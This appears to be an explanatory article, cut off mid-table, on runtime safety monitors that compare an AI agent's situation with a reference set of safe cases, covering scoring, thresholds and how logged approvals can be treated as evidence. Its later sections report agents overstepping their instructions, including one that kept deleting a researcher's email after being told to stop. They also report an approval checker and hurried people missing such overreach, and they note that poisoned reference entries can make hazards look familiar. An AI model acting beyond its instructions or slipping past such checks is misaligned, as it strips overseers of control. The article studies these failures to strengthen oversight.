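# How Runtime Safety Monitors Can Learn Familiar Situations Without Retraining

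## What these monitors do and why their reference sets need updating

A runtime monitor watches an AI system while it works and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. These systems are learned agents, whose behaviour comes from training, such as a robot's control program, a driverless car, or a language model that operates software tools. No training set covers everything such an agent will meet, so one common kind of monitor stores a reference set of situations believed to be safe and raises an alarm when the current situation resembles none of them.

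Suppose a delivery robot works in an office building, and on Monday the cleaners lay a new striped mat in the lobby. The robot could cross it safely, but the monitor halts it because no situation in its reference set includes a striped mat. A supervisor checks the camera and sends the robot on. The monitor halts it again on Tuesday and Wednesday because nobody has added the mat to the reference set. An engineer can prevent these stops by adding it, without retraining the robot or the monitor. But careless additions can make real hazards look familiar too, and an attacker could supply such additions on purpose.

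Robots on public pavements already stall in a similar way. Engadget's *The biggest issues with delivery robots are exactly what you'd think* describes machines that stall at broken sidewalks and unexpected construction, with human supervisors who step in only when necessary. Even simple human checks can become a bottleneck when many vehicles need them at once. When the power failed in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request a confirmation first. According to Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a spike in those requests created a backlog, and the delays added to the congestion. Waymo's account doesn't mention a reference set.

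### The monitoring loop

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes a complete monitoring system built for a small drone that has to land on a marked box. An object detector turns a camera image into a short description of what is visible. A language model converts the description into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar scenes lie close together. The monitor compares this embedding with stored ones from earlier uneventful flights and computes a novelty score. In the simplest version, the score depends only on the closest match. If the score exceeds a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm.

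To set the threshold, the researchers scored each stored example against all the others, excluding itself because it would match perfectly. In their main tests, they set the threshold at the value that 95% of those scores fell below.

When the alarm goes off, the drone doesn't abort at once. Its controller keeps to a path from which it can still land normally, land elsewhere or hover, while a larger, slower language model assesses whether the anomaly matters. Description and embedding together ran about 19 times a second on the drone's own computer, while the slower model took about three seconds. In one test, the alarm was set off by a keyboard on the ground, an object absent from the stored flights. The slower model classified it as harmless and the drone landed. The system kept no record of that result, so a keyboard could trigger the same slow check again. Sinha and colleagues list learning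 from such results as future work.

Stopping suits a delivery robot on a level floor, but the survey *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that it can be the wrong response for a robot that is balancing or carrying a load. *Act, Think or Abstain* (2026) adds an intermediate response for partly unfamiliar scenes, in which the robot reasons for longer before it acts. Where stopping is safe, it can prevent much harm. In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026), 83 of 180 runs with deliberately introduced faults left the safe region when nothing intervened, and 19 did when the alarm locked the robot arm's brakes. That monitor checks a learned safety condition instead of a reference set, but its alarm triggers a stop in the same way and has the same drawback, which is that some stops interrupt runs that would have gone well.

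### Two kinds of error

A false alarm is an alarm in a situation that the agent handles safely, and a miss is a hazardous or truly unfamiliar situation that raises no alarm. The choice of threshold and the rule for combining scores over time both trade false alarms against misses. *VLA-Scope* (Zhu, Liu and Liu, 2026) predicted failures in 1,400 simulated runs of a robot arm under altered conditions. One rule counted any past crossing of the threshold as an alarm, which is the rule a robot follows in effect if it halts at every crossing. By the sixtieth action, this rule had caught 83.5% of the runs that later failed, with false alarms on 50.7% of the successful ones. A rule that used only the current score caught 70.7%, with 12.5% false alarms.

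Researchers often summarise a detector's performance by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* (2021) describes this as the chance that a randomly chosen abnormal input scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC averages over all thresholds, so it can't predict how often a particular robot will stop on a particular day.

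Papers on these monitors use "false positive" in two opposite senses, so each use needs checking. In *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026), a paper on monitoring robots, it means an alarm on a run that succeeds. In *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026), it means a miss, where the detector accepts an unfamiliar input as familiar. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) uses both senses in one sentence, defining the term as a miss but treating it as a measure of false alarms.

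This matters most for the popular figure "FPR@95", the false positive rate when the true positive rate is 95%. If familiar inputs count as positive, the threshold lets 95% of them through, and the figure is the share of unfamiliar inputs that are also let through. If unfamiliar inputs count as positive, the threshold catches 95% of them, and the figure is the share of familiar inputs that raise an alarm. For the delivery robot, a reported 20% could mean one strange object in five goes unnoticed, or one ordinary scene in five stops it. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023) found published benchmarks that use the same name for these two measurements.

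### Turning a score into a p-value

A raw novelty score of 0.30 means little by itself. A conformal p-value turns it into a rank. The engineer sets aside *n* familiar examples that played no part in building the scoring method, scores each one, and sees where the new score falls among them. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, give the standard formula:

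$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of reference scores at least as high as the new score}}{n + 1}$$

Suppose five ordinary lobby scenes score 0.04, 0.07, 0.09, 0.12 and 0.18. A new scene that scores 0.10 has two reference scores above it, so p = (1 + 2)/6 = 0.5, which is unremarkable. The striped mat scores 0.30, higher than all five, so p = 1/6, or about 0.17. With five examples, p cannot be lower than this, so a monitor that alarms at p ≤ 0.05 would never fire. That cut-off requires at least 19 examples, and a cut-off of 0.01 requires at least 99.

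In return, the engineer gets a limit on false alarms. If the new scene comes from the same source as the reference scenes, the chance that p falls at or below a cut-off α is at most α. This is because the new scene is then equally likely to take any rank among the six scenes, so it ranks highest one time in six.

Statisticians call the assumption that examples are "on an equal footing" exchangeability. It means that the order in which the examples arrive makes no difference to their joint probability, as with cards from a shuffled deck. Independent draws from one unchanging source satisfy it. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) note in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* that time series and shifted data violate it. A robot's camera produces both, because frames a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical and a lobby looks different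 in December than in June.

*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) shows that the false-alarm guarantee holds on average over all the reference sets that could have been collected. A monitor with a single, unlucky reference set can therefore give too many false alarms for as long as it uses that set. The paper also constructs stricter p-values whose guarantee holds for a chosen fraction of reference sets, though they sometimes catch fewer real outliers. Neither version limits how many outliers the monitor misses.

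### Unfamiliar situations and dangerous ones

The alarm at the mat was correct as novelty detection but false as safety monitoring. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that only the second judgement should count. They define a network's scope as the set of inputs on which its answer is correct, and call the detection of all other inputs out-of-model-scope detection. A novelty detector instead flags inputs unlike the training data.

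Even a perfect novelty detector would miss some of a network's mistakes. The researchers simulated such a detector, which they could do because they knew which test images came from the training source. They paired each of three standard image collections with nine abnormal sets, which contained images of classes absent from training, images that had been brightened, blurred or pixelated, or images altered to fool the network. Testing two network designs on these 27 pairings gave 54 scenarios. For the absent classes, which should be the easiest case because the network cannot be right about them, the median share of errors caught was below 0.93. In at least half of those scenarios, therefore, the detector missed more than 7% of the errors, all of them on images that counted as familiar. Results were worse for the distorted and adversarial images, where the detector also rejected many correct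 answers. In one illustration, brightening the images cut accuracy by about 13% but left more than 80% of the answers correct.

The 7% depends on the mix of test images, which favored novelty detection. A delivery robot spends nearly all day in corridors it has seen before, so a larger share of its errors would probably come from familiar scenes.

Guérin and colleagues also ran six real monitors through the same scenarios and found that the monitors ranked differently at detecting novelty than at catching errors, so published novelty results are a poor guide for a buyer. The study also found a benefit to leaving misclassified images out of the reference set. One network misclassified 127 of its own 50,000 training images. Leaving such images out when fitting a simple monitor takes almost no extra work, and it slightly raised the average share of errors caught, from 0.75 to 0.77, while precision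 stayed at about 0.68.

Lin and colleagues show the opposite mismatch, safe behaviour in unfamiliar conditions, on the cart-pole. In this standard control exercise, a cart moves left and right to keep a hinged pole upright. Their controller was a network with one hidden layer of 64 neurons. They counted a run as safe if the pole stayed within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre for 20 time steps. They then changed gravity, pole length and pole mass, and averaged 100 simulations for each setting. They recorded how likely the resulting motion would have been under the training conditions, and how much margin remained before the pole or cart reached its limit.

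Likelihood peaked only at the training setting. For many other settings it dropped sharply while the safety margin stayed high. The controller handled changes in pole mass on average, but did worse as gravity rose and over a certain range of pole lengths. A novelty monitor would have flagged all of these changes alike. The controller was tested on a toy system with a four-number state, and a camera-guided robot can fail in many more ways.

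In the robot-arm runs that Zhu and colleagues collected, novelty still seemed to help predict failure. Of the 1,400 runs under altered conditions, 751 succeeded, and failure rates ranged from 27.5% when objects had moved to 77.5% when the camera had moved. Their first-stage detector flagged 1,184 runs as unfamiliar, and 604 of those failed, so an alarm on every flagged run would have been needless nearly half the time. The detector passed the other 216 runs as familiar, but 45 of those, about a fifth, still failed.

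The monitor in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) therefore raises an alarm only when the scene is unfamiliar and the robot's proposed actions are also highly uncertain. Under that rule, the mat might not trigger an alarm if the steering program produces consistent actions there. The monitor would also raise no alarm if the robot's actions were consistently wrong.

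### What to do about the mat

Many false alarms come from gaps in the reference set. In simulated driving, one image-based version of the monitor by Sinha and colleagues gave false alarms on 5% of normal scenes. The rate rose to 57% when its stored scenes came only from other routes, because small visual differences along an unseen road triggered it. An engineer facing repeated false alarms can retrain, raise the threshold or extend the reference set.

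Retraining may mean teaching the robot about mats or refitting the monitor on its own false alarms. It can remove needless alarms, as it did in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* for one system that never left its safe region. But it needs new labelled data, computing infrastructure and specialists. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari, 2026) puts the delay in regulated manufacturing at weeks to months, partly because the people who can retrain a model are not the people who see its errors every day. After the robot is retrained on mats, someone also has to repeat the earlier tests on the ramps and the lift.

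Raising the threshold takes a minute, but the new threshold applies everywhere in the building. If the threshold is 0.20 and the mat scores 0.30, raising it to 0.35 lets the robot cross the mat. Suppose a glass door left ajar scores 0.28. Any threshold high enough to let the robot cross the mat would also fail to stop it at the door.

Adding an example to the reference set changes the scores only of similar inputs. When the supervisor marks Monday's stop as safe, the mat's embedding goes into the set. On Tuesday the mat's closest match is its own stored embedding, so its score falls almost to zero, while the door still scores 0.28. The edit takes effect at once, and someone who knows the building but not machine learning can make it. Abbas and colleagues designed their factory-inspection system for such people to update.

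The drawbacks here are less visible. Someone has to judge each case correctly, and searching the set takes longer as it grows. The engineer picked the new entries because they raised alarms, so they aren't a random sample, and p-values computed for the old set lose their guarantee until someone recalculates them with fresh examples. Approving one case also makes the monitor more likely to accept cases near it. A puddle on the striped mat might have scored 0.34 on Monday, but with the dry mat in the reference set it might score 0.12, and the robot would drive into the puddle.

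## Building the first reference set and scoring unfamiliarity

The difference between a wet mat's score and a dry mat's depends on decisions the engineer makes before the robot's first shift. The engineer has to choose what the embedding describes, which scenes to store, how much to thin them out, how to score a new scene against them, and how high a score should stop the robot.

### What to embed

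A monitor can react only to the differences between scenes that its embedding preserves. Sinha and colleagues tested their system, AESOP, with two kinds of embedding in simulated driving. The hazards were a picture of a stop sign on a billboard and a truck carrying unlit traffic lights. One version used CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, to embed the camera image directly. The other used Mistral, a language model, to embed a written list of the objects in view. When the reference set covered the test routes, both versions gave false alarms on 5% of normal scenes. The text version caught 95% of the hazardous scenes, and the image version caught 86%.

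The researchers then removed every route where a hazard appeared from the reference set. The image version's false alarms rose to the 57% mentioned earlier, but the text version's rose only to 19%. CLIP's embedding mixes the street's contents with its appearance, and a list of objects leaves out most of the appearance.

The text version needs an accurate list, though. For these figures, the researchers corrected the object detector's mistakes. With the detector's raw output, the text version's accuracy was at most 0.70, compared with 0.94 with corrected lists. The detector often described ordinary stop signs in the simulation as "an image of a stop sign", which is the correct description of the billboard hazard.

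The wording around the list matters too. In early experiments, embedding an object's name alone did not capture how the object related to the robot's job, so the researchers added the robot, its current task and the monitor's purpose to the text. On the real drone, the text also recorded where each object was. Other drones on the ground were familiar from earlier flights, but a drone on the landing box still set off the alarm.

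Factory inspection needs a finer embedding, because a scratch may cover a tiny part of a photograph. *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Roth, Pemula and colleagues, 2021) introduced PatchCore, a widely copied method that compares photographs of manufactured parts with photographs of good ones. It cuts each image into small patches and stores an embedding for each patch, blended with its neighbours so that a slight shift in position matters less. A part counts as abnormal if any of its patches does. The embeddings come from the middle layers of a ready-made image classifier, because the last layers lose local detail and specialise in telling everyday objects apart. On a standard benchmark of 15 product types, PatchCore reached an AUROC of up to 0.996.

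In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) read the layers near the output instead, because their monitor looks for objects of a kind the network never learned, and a network groups its inputs by kind in its late layers. Neither choice is right for every monitor. For the delivery robot, a quick test is to embed a few pairs that the monitor must tell apart, such as the dry mat and the mat with a puddle, and check whether the two views in each pair are farther apart than two ordinary views of the lobby.

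### Which examples to store

Adding variety to the reference set helps more than adding recordings. Sinha and colleagues tested this on 20,791 written scenarios for a warehouse robot, a driverless taxi and a flying taxi. Each scenario combined a few "concepts", meaning objects or objects in a particular relation, such as a helipad or an icy helipad. Accuracy rose with the logarithm of the number of stored examples, so each doubling of the set produced roughly the same gain. Accuracy also rose linearly with the share of all normal concepts that the set contained.

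The flying taxi was the hardest case because its normal and abnormal scenes were so similar. For example, a flying bird was normal, but a swarming flock was abnormal. The researchers suggest that a monitor may mistake the flock for the bird unless its reference set also includes other normal flying objects, such as a blimp.

For the delivery robot, another hundred recordings of the empty corridor would therefore add little. The engineer would do better to list the floors, lighting conditions, door positions and kinds of people that the robot handles safely, and check that the reference set contains each of them.

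To build the drone's reference set, the researchers flew the drone over ordinary clutter, noted every distinct object description, and embedded every combination of up to four descriptions. This fills the set quickly, but it also marks as safe combinations that nobody has observed. A trolley in the corridor and a closing lift door may each be harmless to the delivery robot, but together they may trap it.

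Henzinger and colleagues left out training images that their network had misclassified, which seemed to reduce misses in their experiments. Guérin and colleagues also measured a gain from this precaution, though a small one.

### Compressing the set

A method that stores every patch of every image soon has a very large set to search. PatchCore therefore keeps a subset chosen so that no discarded example lies far from a kept one. If $M$ is the full set and $C$ the subset, the ideal choice is

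$$C^* = \arg\min_{C\subset M}\ \max_{m\in M}\ \min_{n\in C}\lVert m-n\rVert_2$$

The inner minimum is the distance from an example to its closest kept neighbour. The maximum is the largest of these distances, and the outer minimum selects the subset that makes it as small as possible. This is the k-center problem. Solving it exactly is impractical for large sets, so PatchCore uses a greedy procedure that repeatedly adds the example farthest from its closest kept neighbour until the subset reaches the desired size. To save time, it measures these distances on shortened versions of the embeddings.

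Suppose five stored examples have embeddings with only two numbers each: (0,0), (1,0), (0,1), (1,1) and (2,1). If the procedure starts with (0,0), it next keeps (2,1), the farthest point, which is √5, or about 2.24, away. Each of the other three points is now 1 away from its nearest kept point. Stopping here cuts the set from five points to two, with a largest gap of 1.

If a new scene is at distance $d$ from its closest neighbour in the full set, its distance from the compressed set is at least $d$ and at most $d$ plus that gap. With a fixed threshold, compression can therefore add false alarms but not misses.

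Random selection has no such limit, and Roth and colleagues show that it can miss whole clusters of normal examples. *LUMIN* (Yang, 2026) tested three families of selection method on the same product benchmark and found that no two methods differed reliably once the set held more than ten images. With smaller sets, the choice of method mainly affected how much results varied between random draws.

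The two findings are compatible. Yang selected whole images, while PatchCore selects patches. Factory photographs also share a fixed camera and a plain background, so almost any ten resemble the rest. A delivery robot's normal scenes vary more, and some are rare. If the robot has encountered a fire drill twice in a year, a random sample will probably drop both recordings, while the greedy procedure will probably keep one.

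Because the greedy procedure favors isolated points, it is risky when the pool contains errors. A hazardous scene stored by mistake may resemble nothing else in the pool, and the procedure will then select it among the first. The procedure also normally needs the whole pool before it starts, but *Mahalanobis PatchCore* (2026) describes a version that builds the set within a fixed amount of memory.

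### Scoring a new scene

The simplest novelty score is the distance from the new embedding $x$ to the closest stored one. Another common choice, and the simplest of those in AESOP, is the highest cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two embeddings and ignores their lengths. A minus sign turns it into a novelty score, so that higher still means less familiar:

$$s_{\text{dist}}(x)=\min_{m\in M}\lVert x-m\rVert_2 \qquad\qquad s_{\cos}(x)=-\max_{m\in M}\frac{x\cdot m}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert m\rVert}$$

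If every embedding has length 1, the squared distance between two of them equals 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, so the two scores rank scenes identically.

A score based only on the closest example is sensitive to a single odd entry, so some monitors combine several. In the flying-taxi tests by Sinha and colleagues, scores based on the 3, 5 or 10 closest examples did well throughout, while scores based on only the closest did poorly for most language models when the set was small. Once the set covered every normal concept, the number of examples used changed accuracy by only about 5% for three of the four models. On the real drone, using only the closest example worked best, which the researchers attributed to the scene's limited variety. *Optimizing PatchCore for Few/many-shot Anomaly Detection* (2023) also reports a small improvement from using only the closest example, but doesn't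 test that choice separately.

The number of neighbours also affects how much one new entry can lower the score. The striped mat scored 0.30 against a threshold of 0.20. If the score is the average distance to the five closest examples, and each was about 0.30 from the mat, then storing the mat once lowers its score on the next visit to only about (0 + 4 × 0.30)/5 = 0.24, and the robot would still stop. If the monitor used only the closest example, the score would fall to about 0 and the robot would continue.

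PatchCore scores the most abnormal patch by its distance to the closest stored patch, then raises the score if that stored patch is itself far from the others. A match with a rare normal example is therefore weaker evidence that the patch is normal than a match with a common one.

Henzinger and colleagues avoid searching for neighbours altogether. For each class $c$ that the network can recognise, they record the values of $d$ neurons on the correctly classified training images. They then store only the lowest and highest value of each neuron, which together form a box:

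$$B_c=[l_1,u_1]\times\dots\times[l_d,u_d],\qquad l_i=\min_{v\in V_c}v_i,\quad u_i=\max_{v\in V_c}v_i$$

Here $V_c$ is the set of recorded values for that class. When the network assigns a new image to class $c$, the monitor accepts the answer if every neuron's value falls within its interval, and otherwise raises an alarm. On a laptop, the monitor checked 10,000 handwritten digits in about two seconds. A box takes up the same memory whether it summarises a hundred images or a million.

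Boxes can enclose a lot of empty space. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) gives an example with five points. Three are towards the upper left, at (0.2, 0.8), (0.1, 1.0) and (0.1, 0.5), and two are towards the lower right, at (1.0, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.2). One box around all five runs from 0.1 to 1.0 in the first direction and from 0.2 to 1.0 in the second. It accepts the corner (1.0, 1.0), although the closest example is 0.7 away. Splitting the points into these two groups gives two smaller boxes, neither of which contains that corner. Together they touch only 7 of the 25 cells in a grid laid over the large box. Henzinger and colleagues split each class into groups like this, adding groups until another one brings little improvement.

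They also extended the boxes with the test images of the known classes, then measured false alarms on those same images. False alarms disappeared, which was guaranteed because a box always accepts the points used to build it. The detection of unknown classes often barely changed, which is more informative because the larger boxes could have covered those classes too.

Boxes have a drawback when people will edit the set. The five points in the compression example fill a box from 0 to 2 in one direction and 0 to 1 in the other. If someone adds (4,1), the box stretches to 4 in the first direction and also accepts (3,0), which is at least 1.41 away from every stored point. The box doesn't record which example set its edge, so removing a bad addition means rebuilding the box from saved data.

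Wu and colleagues add a second set of boxes around the network's past mistakes. Their monitor accepts an input that falls only in the boxes for correct answers, returns "uncertain" for an input that falls in both kinds, and rejects everything else. The overlap shows an engineer where the chosen neurons fail to separate correct answers from mistakes.

### Setting the threshold

The stored examples can also supply the threshold. AESOP's leave-one-out rule scores each of the $N$ examples against the others and sets the threshold at the lowest value that a chosen share α of these scores does not exceed:

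$$\tau=\min\left\{q:\ \frac{\#\{i:\ s(m_i;\ M\setminus\{m_i\})\le q\}}{N}\ \ge\ \alpha\right\}$$

In the five-point set, every point is 1 away from its closest neighbour, so the threshold is 1 for any choice of α. A new point at (4,1) is 2 away from its closest neighbour, (2,1), and the monitor flags it. A new point at (1.5, 1) scores 0.5 and passes.

If each point could match itself, all five scores would be 0, the threshold would be 0, and the monitor would flag everything except exact copies of stored scenes.

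Near-copies cause the same problem. Suppose a camera recorded each of the five scenes twice, with embeddings 0.01 apart. When the engineer removes one recording, the other remains, so the threshold drops to 0.01 and the harmless point at (1.5, 1) sets off an alarm. Video consists almost entirely of near-copies. The engineer can avoid this problem by leaving out a whole run, route or day at a time, so that each score reflects a situation that isn't already in the rest of the set. The jump in false alarms for the image version on new driving routes shows how much this can matter.

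Compression can instead raise the threshold. The greedy procedure reduced the five points to (0,0) and (2,1), which are 2.24 apart. If the engineer applies the leave-one-out rule to those two, the threshold becomes 2.24, and the point at (4,1), which scores 2, is not flagged. Scoring the three discarded points against the two kept ones gives 1 each time and restores the original threshold.

The share α sets how many familiar scenes the monitor may stop. In the flying-taxi tests, raising α from 75% to 95% increased accuracy from 0.83 to 0.94 with Mistral's embeddings. That gain depends on the test's mix of normal and abnormal scenes, and a higher threshold always risks missing more abnormal scenes.

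An engineer who has some examples of hazards can use them to check how many the monitor catches. For the real drone, Sinha and colleagues placed unfamiliar objects in the scene, some of them on the landing box, and chose a threshold that caught at least 90% of these anomalies. Henzinger and colleagues adjust their boxes in a similar way. On handwritten digits, with five digits known and five unknown, enlarging every box by a factor of 0.09 removed all the false alarms.

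### The slower check after an alarm

In the flying-taxi tests, AESOP's fast comparison detected anomalies more accurately than GPT-4, a much larger model. Its accuracy was 0.94 with Mistral and 0.93 with a far smaller embedding model. GPT-4, prompted to reason step by step about whether the scene was abnormal, reached 0.86. The test favoured the stored set in one respect, since GPT-4 had no access to the robot's past experience.

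In AESOP, the larger model is meant to judge whether an anomaly is dangerous. For the flying taxi, a fighter jet was a dangerous anomaly and a plane on a known flight path was a harmless one. GPT-4, reasoning step by step, called for a fallback in 89% of the dangerous cases and 10% of the harmless ones, compared with 82% and 28% for GPT-3.5. In the warehouse, both models called for a fallback in every dangerous case, but GPT-3.5 also did so in 52% of the harmless cases, while GPT-4 did so in none.

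These models are several generations old, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes, but the trade-off between accuracy and speed remains. GPT-4 took about 19 seconds per answer and GPT-3.5 about three, so the researchers flew the real drone with GPT-3.5, the weaker model.

The robot also has to keep its fallback options reachable while it waits for the model's answer. In 500 simulated flights, AESOP's controller allowed time for the answer and always reached the landing area that the model selected. A controller that planned fallback routes but ignored the delay succeeded in 23% of flights, and one that planned a route only after the answer arrived succeeded in 15%.

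If the monitor learned from the slow model's verdicts, as Sinha and colleagues propose, a harmless object such as the keyboard would not trigger the slow check twice. But at GPT-4's error rate, the slow model would call about one in nine dangerous anomalies harmless. If the monitor stored such a verdict unchecked, the same hazard would later pass the fast comparison without being sent to the slow model again.

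### Robot monitors without a stored set

Three recent monitors for learned robot policies don't use a searchable reference set. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes Sentinel, which combines two checks. Many robot policies plan a short sequence of movements, carry out the first few and then plan again, so consecutive plans overlap. Sentinel's first check measures how much the overlapping parts disagree and adds up the disagreement over the run. The second uses a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, to assess from a video of the run whether the robot is making progress. Sentinel uses successful runs only to set the first check's threshold.

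On a real robot pushing a chair, Sentinel detected all ten failed runs and raised one false alarm in ten successful ones. Its threshold came from just ten earlier successful runs. Ten calibration runs cannot guarantee a false-alarm rate below one in eleven, because the threshold uses the same rank arithmetic as p-values.

Agia also tested monitors that measure how closely a scene's embedding resembles those from successful runs. In one task, two simulated robots had to close a box, and they succeeded 41% of the time when the box was an unfamiliar size. All three embedding-based monitors raised an alarm on every one of those successes, which shows why researchers have tried other methods. Sentinel's plan-comparison check raised no alarm on 93% of the successes and caught 99% of the failures. The embedding-based approach performed well on another task, pushing a T-shaped block. The stored examples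 stayed fixed, so the tests didn't measure how many false alarms would remain after someone added a few successful runs with the new boxes.

FIPER, the monitor by Römer and colleagues, raises an alarm only when the scene is unfamiliar and the actions are uncertain. To score unfamiliarity, it uses a network with fixed random weights and a second network trained to imitate the first one's outputs on scenes from successful runs. The second network imitates the first poorly on unfamiliar scenes, so the size of its error serves as the novelty score. Römer and colleagues compared FIPER with a method that stores the centres of clusters of successful scenes. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs that raise no alarm. Over five tasks, FIPER averaged 0.78, while the cluster method averaged only 0.61 because it raised alarms on about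 three-quarters of the successful runs.

Most of that difference comes from FIPER's second signal. FIPER's novelty score alone averaged 0.67, not far above the stored clusters. On a block-stacking task, the clusters did slightly better than the full FIPER system.

*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) trains its monitor on failed runs as well as successful ones. One part of the monitor estimates from the current camera view whether the run is going wrong. Another predicts the result of the movements the robot is about to make, and either part can raise the alarm. On a set of simulated household tasks with the OpenVLA policy, ReAP had a balanced accuracy of 0.77 and FIPER 0.81. ReAP's warnings came much earlier, on average a third of the way through a failed run, compared with four-fifths for FIPER. These averages count a missed failure as a warning at the very end of the run.

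None of the three lets a supervisor mark the striped mat as familiar by adding an entry. For FIPER or ReAP, an engineer would have to collect runs across the mat and retrain a network. Sentinel has no familiarity score to correct, and would probably raise no alarm about the mat as long as the robot kept moving and its plans stayed consistent. An engineer could replace FIPER's trained novelty score with a reference set, which can be updated without retraining, and keep FIPER's check on the robot's actions.

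## Choosing which logged decisions count as evidence of safety

After a month of deliveries, the robot's log contains thousands of decisions. Supervisors cleared some alarms, somebody took over the controls a few times, and most scenes passed without an alarm. Any of these scenes could be added to the reference set. A wrong entry makes the monitor more likely to accept similar scenes, so the engineer first has to ask how strong the evidence is that the logged scene was safe.

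### What each kind of decision proves

The best evidence that a scene was safe is a careful review by someone who knows the job. A human takeover is strong evidence that the scene was dangerous. A second model's verdict is weaker evidence, an uneventful outcome is weaker still, and the monitor's own acceptance is almost no evidence at all.

Even an expert can be wrong if she hurries or if the screen shows her too little. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge a language-model agent's action may lie outside the action. For example, deleting a folder is routine if last night's backup worked, but it can permanently destroy data if the backup failed.

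When a supervisor takes the controls, she has decided that the robot should not continue. This is a good reason to exclude the preceding seconds from the reference set, although she may only have been impatient. If nobody takes over, that is weak evidence of safety unless the log also shows that somebody was watching and had time to act. Intervention can also come too late. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes an agent that began deleting a safety researcher's email despite an instruction to confirm first, and continued after being told to stop.

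A second model can judge far more cases than a person can. Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, can send its riskier commands to such a model for approval. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this checker blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that an earlier request or approval covered the action. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed code change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. AESOP's slow model also classified some dangerous anomalies as harmless.

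An unsafe decision can turn out well by luck. If the robot slips on one in 20 crossings of a wet patch, a single crossing will go well 95% of the time. If crossings are independent, it takes 59 crossings without a slip to be 95% confident that the true slip rate is below one in 20, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. *MemGuard* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) warns of "accidental successes" in the stored experience of language-model agents. In its example, a web agent learns to edit the first row of a filtered table, which works until a later table has a different order. Harm can also appear after the log entry closes, as when the robot nicks a cable that fails a week later.

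The monitor's own acceptance adds no outside judgement, and a monitor that admits scenes on that basis can reinforce its own mistakes.

### How often people approve without scrutiny

Programming agents provide the best recent measurements of hurried approval because they ask for permission so often. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that they read plans more closely.

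The company also directly tested how carefully people check permission prompts. It hired 1,053 testers and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The automatic checker blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

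A hurried approval therefore seems to be weaker evidence than a second model's verdict, and it adds little to that verdict. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the checker allowed. If their errors had been unrelated to the checker's, they would have refused about 16. Some commands apparently looked harmless to both, so agreement between a person and a model is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

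Anthropic sells the checker. The testers were not working on their own projects, so a supervisor responsible for her own building may do better. Still, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, found similar lapses among 36 programmers who knew that the automatic checks on an agent's code covered only basic functions. When the code passed the checks but contained a hidden defect, the programmers failed to fix it in 43 of 71 cases. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others.

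The programmers' vigilance also seemed to fade quickly. They resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a sound piece of code came in between. The second group is small, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

People sometimes approve an action because they don't mind it, which doesn't mean they judged it safe. Yan asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond its assigned tasks, and participants who decided on every action approved these 40% of the time. They approved 88% of requests to call the airport about a flight and 35% of requests to read private messages. Another group wrote rules in advance, mostly telling the agent to ask first, and approved 67% of the out-of-task actions it asked about.

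Weak approvals remain weak evidence even when they are repeated. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao et al., 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, warns against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences because they may reflect fatigue. Ten one-second approvals of the striped mat should therefore not be counted as ten reviews.

An engineer can improve the evidence by asking reviewers for fewer judgements. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, treats human attention as a limited resource that each review request uses. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an 84% drop in Claude Code's approval prompts when commands could run without approval inside a sandbox, an environment that limits what they can reach. The engineer can also copy the testers' experiment by occasionally placing known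 hazards in the review queue to learn how many the site's own reviewers catch.

### What the log has to hold

A log that says only "alarm cleared" can't distinguish a careful review from a reflexive click. A more useful record of Monday's stop would contain the following:

| Field | Entry for the striped mat | Later use |
|---|---|---|
| Raw input | Camera images from before and during the stop | Computing a new embedding, or reviewing the scene again |
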